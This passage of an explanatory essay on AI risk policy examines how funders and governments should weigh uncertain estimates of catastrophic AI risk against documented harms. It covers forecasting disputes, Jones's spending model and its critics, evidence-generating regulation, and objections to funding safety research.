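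Their main example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median skilled forecaster put it at 0.38%. These medians fall on opposite sides of the 2% limit in the budget example. Someone at 0.38% should ignore the tail, while someone at 3% should pay for the research if waiting costs nothing.

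A good track record doesn't show whose estimate of a small risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk run too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters.

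Part of their argument concerns legitimacy rather than accuracy. They argue that a democratic government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that it can't justify a ban on publishing model weights with a number that reasonable people may reject. This applies much less strongly to a research grant, which restricts nobody.

The argument does not remove the need to choose, because any division of a budget implies some probability of catastrophe. A reader points out in a comment under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that restrictions would raise it. The essay concludes that governments should adopt policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Cheap research does well by that standard, because it is worth funding under a much wider range of priors than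 expensive research.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. It calls for more funding for research on risks, including questions that current safety research neglects. For instance, little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. The paper also suggests joint studies by researchers who disagree.

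Yet Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will produce agreement, because the two sides start from different worldviews. Some policies would help if one side is right and do harm if the other is. For example, making powerful models openly available would spread power and strengthen defences if AI is a normal technology, but it could release a superintelligence that nobody could control. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour such policies for now and want governments to be ready to change course. By the logic of the budget example, evidence is worth most for these policies, because learning which side is right would reverse the decision.

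### Rules that produce evidence

A government can get evidence without paying for all of it. If the law made developers carry out or disclose the research in the example, the foundation would keep its whole 100 units:

expected yield = 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 150 = 235

Free research is also worth doing whatever the prior, as long as it causes no delay. It still has a cost, but the company whose product creates the uncertainty now bears it.

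People on both sides of the dispute over the standard of proof support rules of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues write that policy must draw on scientific understanding and help to generate it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends several forms of evidence-generating policy. It also takes a broad view of what counts as evidence, because AI has no established science of testing and cannot rely on randomised trials as medicine does. Narayanan and Kapoor support reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for researchers who examine AI systems, and transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. They add that officials judging any AI policy should consider how it affects the available evidence. For example, open models make outside research easier, while closed ones may make it easier for the company to monitor use.

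Casper and colleagues set out 15 regulatory goals for producing evidence and found that all seven jurisdictions they examined could adopt substantially more of them. They criticise the 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others for setting milestones too vague for anyone to tell when they have been reached. For example, the article asked for a classification of AI risks, although the AI Risk Repository had already published one. The 2025 Science article is closer to their position, since it recommends that policymakers speed up the production of evidence as well as wait for it.

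Officials also need evidence in a form they can use. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, the Science article proposes that governments help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that experts are unlikely to agree, this process may at best produce an accurate account of their disagreements.

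### How much money the tail could justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes the risk of extinction by AI as given and leaves out any chance to learn about it. His main case gives no weight to future generations. He uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to weigh safety rules against their cost. It is about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. By comparison, he says, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

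His model chooses spending x to solve:

max over x of u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

δ(x) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φe^(−αx)]

Here y is income, u measures how much people value what they consume, V is the value of their remaining lives, and β discounts the future. δ₀ is the probability of extinction without any spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how well spending works. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending could remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

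In Jones's model, optimal spending to reduce the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if the model counts one future generation as large as the present one. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn randomly from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, was a minimum.

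These figures are too high given the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. In the model, the remaining life of an average person ten years from now is worth about 122 years of consumption after discounting. The reduction in risk is therefore worth 0.33% × 122, or about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of its cost. The March 2025 draft uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

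Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best spending is then zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%, and it rises to 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Most of the simulations would also come out at zero. But Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and those figures would still support very large spending. Counting future people also supports it, since including one future generation raises the best spending at a risk of 1% from zero to about 5% of GDP.

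Chevalier (2025), commenting on the paper in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest much more but doubts that it will. She compares AI with asteroids, since both could kill everyone and one country's spending against either also protects the rest. She estimates that the United States has spent $3 billion on a programme that halved its risk from asteroids. That implies a value of about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. Her estimate treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving those strikes out raises the value to about $1.2 million, still well below Jones's figure.

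Past spending shows what governments are willing to pay rather than what they should pay, and Chevalier suggests reasons why the two might differ. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the deaths, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also free-ride on each other's spending. With AI, the problem could be worse than free-riding, because a country that sees others slow down may take more risk to get ahead.

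In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions the model itself. He notes that the deaths from COVID-19 and the costs of fighting it were much clearer than those of AI risk. He raises climate change as another possible parallel, though its trends are more predictable and its catastrophes more concrete, and puts US spending on limiting it at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. He also doubts that anyone can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposed safety measures affect both. The model assumes a single, permanent choice, whereas people will learn about the danger as they go. A government that distrusts its probabilities might also prefer the policy that does best in the worst case. In the budget example, that means judging by the highest probability it finds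 plausible. Documented harms still beat the safeguard by 150 to 120 if that probability is 12%, but the safeguard wins by 200 to 150 if it is 20%.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply an ordinary government test, whether the benefits to citizens exceed the costs, to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. With a low value of $7 million per life and heavy discounting, the benefit is $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to Americans already alive. If the package lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more likely, the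 benefits would be more than five times the cost.

Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's proposal goes to defences against pandemics, so the case for AI spending needs to be assessed separately. They allot up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance, which on their figures would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. In Jones's main case, the first $10 billion lowers it by only about 1 in 900,000. Neither figure comes from a measurement. The two analyses disagree mostly about how much early spending reduces risk, so research into how effective safety work is could be worth more to a funder than another estimate of the risk itself. A commenter on *AI Safety Remains Underfunded by More Than 3 OOMs*, an October 2025 forum post that discussed Jones's paper, asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys.

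### What funders have spent

The known sums are small compared with these proposals. In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Security Institute. Shulman and Thornley cite $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy invited applications for technical safety research funding and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that the US Congress and president had maintained spending on asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

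The forum post's title claims that safety work receives less than a thousandth of what it should ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). That comparison has the same problem as Jones's figures. Shulman and Thornley's more modest benchmark of $10 billion over a decade would average $1 billion a year, which is still several times any of the sums above.

There seems to be no published estimate of how much any of this money has reduced the risk of catastrophe. It has produced information, such as the AI Security Institute's measurement of how quickly agents' hacking abilities double, which governments can use to judge how early a warning has to come. Whether that information was worth the money depends on what governments do with it.

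### Objections to paying for research

Industries have used calls for more research to put off regulation. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, officially to study the effects of smoking on health. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) says its real aim was to create a false impression of controversy and delay public health measures. The paper models scientists who learn from each other's results, adds an industry that spreads propaganda, and finds that the propaganda can in principle be very effective. Fossil-fuel companies did something similar. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming accurately for decades while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty.

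An industry can mislead people with genuine results by publishing only the favorable ones. Suppose that an AI danger is real and a company runs the 80% test ten times. About two of the results will be negative by chance. If the company publishes only those two, a government that initially put the probability of the danger at 10% and takes the results at face value will lower its estimate to about 0.5%. If it had seen all ten, it would have been almost certain that the danger was real.

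Casper and colleagues see signs of the same pattern in AI. They note that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had for-profit affiliations that it did not disclose, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. The article later added a note that some of its authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. Readers need to know about such interests, even though having them doesn't make an argument wrong.

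The answer to this objection is to change how governments commission research, not to abandon it. A study becomes a means of delay when governments can't act without it, it has no deadline, and the regulated company controls what gets published. A government can take cheap measures while the study runs, set a date for the decision, say beforehand which results would change it, and require publication of every result. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to US agencies, uses an existing distinction between issue advocates, who bring evidence that narrows the choice to the policy they favour, and honest brokers, whose evidence widens it. A call for research deserves suspicion, whoever makes it, if it doesn't specify a decision that the research could change.

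Another worry is that safety research speeds up AI itself. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so companies may deploy it sooner and more widely. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ren and others found that many tests of a model's harmlessness mostly measured its general ability. The commenter on the forum post notes that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse.

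Even a small increase in danger caused by the research could cancel its benefit. In the budget example, research adds 61.5 units to the expected yield. If a catastrophe would cause 10,000 units of harm, of which the foundation's whole budget could prevent only 1,000, and the research raised the probability of danger from 10% to 10.7%, the added expected harm would exceed the gain.

Safety research can also make models more capable, so it should be chosen carefully. Studies of how criminals use AI, or of whether a model can break into computers, help governments judge the danger without improving the model much. Work on making models more controllable is more likely to improve them, but it also has more potential benefit because it can reduce the danger as well as measure it. A funder can ask, as Ren and others did, whether progress on a proposed safety measure only reflects progress in general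 ability.

Research may also persuade nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the report on the 2022 tournament, which found that "few minds were changed" even among the most active participants, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. But they were exchanging arguments, with little new evidence, and a funder doesn't need to persuade everyone. In the budget example, if delay does no harm, research is worth funding as long as there is at least a 20% chance that a finding of real danger would change how the budget is spent. That chance is higher if the people who control the budget help to design the study and agree in advance what would count as an answer. If they have already made up their minds, the money is better spent directly.

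The people AI is already harming have the strongest complaint against research. Without it, they receive all 150 units of protection. With it, they receive none if the danger turns out to be real and 135 if it doesn't, an expected 121.5. Research raises the total, but it reduces their protection without their consent.

A funder can pay for research without making the people with the most to gain from help wait, though its expected yield is lower than if it held back all its remaining money. The example so far has assumed that every unit spent on documented harms prevents the same amount of harm, but in practice the best programmes come first. Suppose the first 50 units prevent 2.5 each and the next 50 prevent only 0.5 each, which still makes 150 in total. A foundation that can't do research should then spend 50 on documented harms and 50 on the safeguard, for an expected yield of 175. If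 it spends 10 on research and holds back the other 90 until the answer arrives, the expected yield is 220.5, ignoring any losses from delay. If it instead spends 50 on the best programmes at once and 10 on research, and holds back only 40, the expected yield is 183, which is still more than it could achieve without research.

Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Chip buyers would then pay for the research, and a foundation working on fraud or discrimination could keep its budget for that work.
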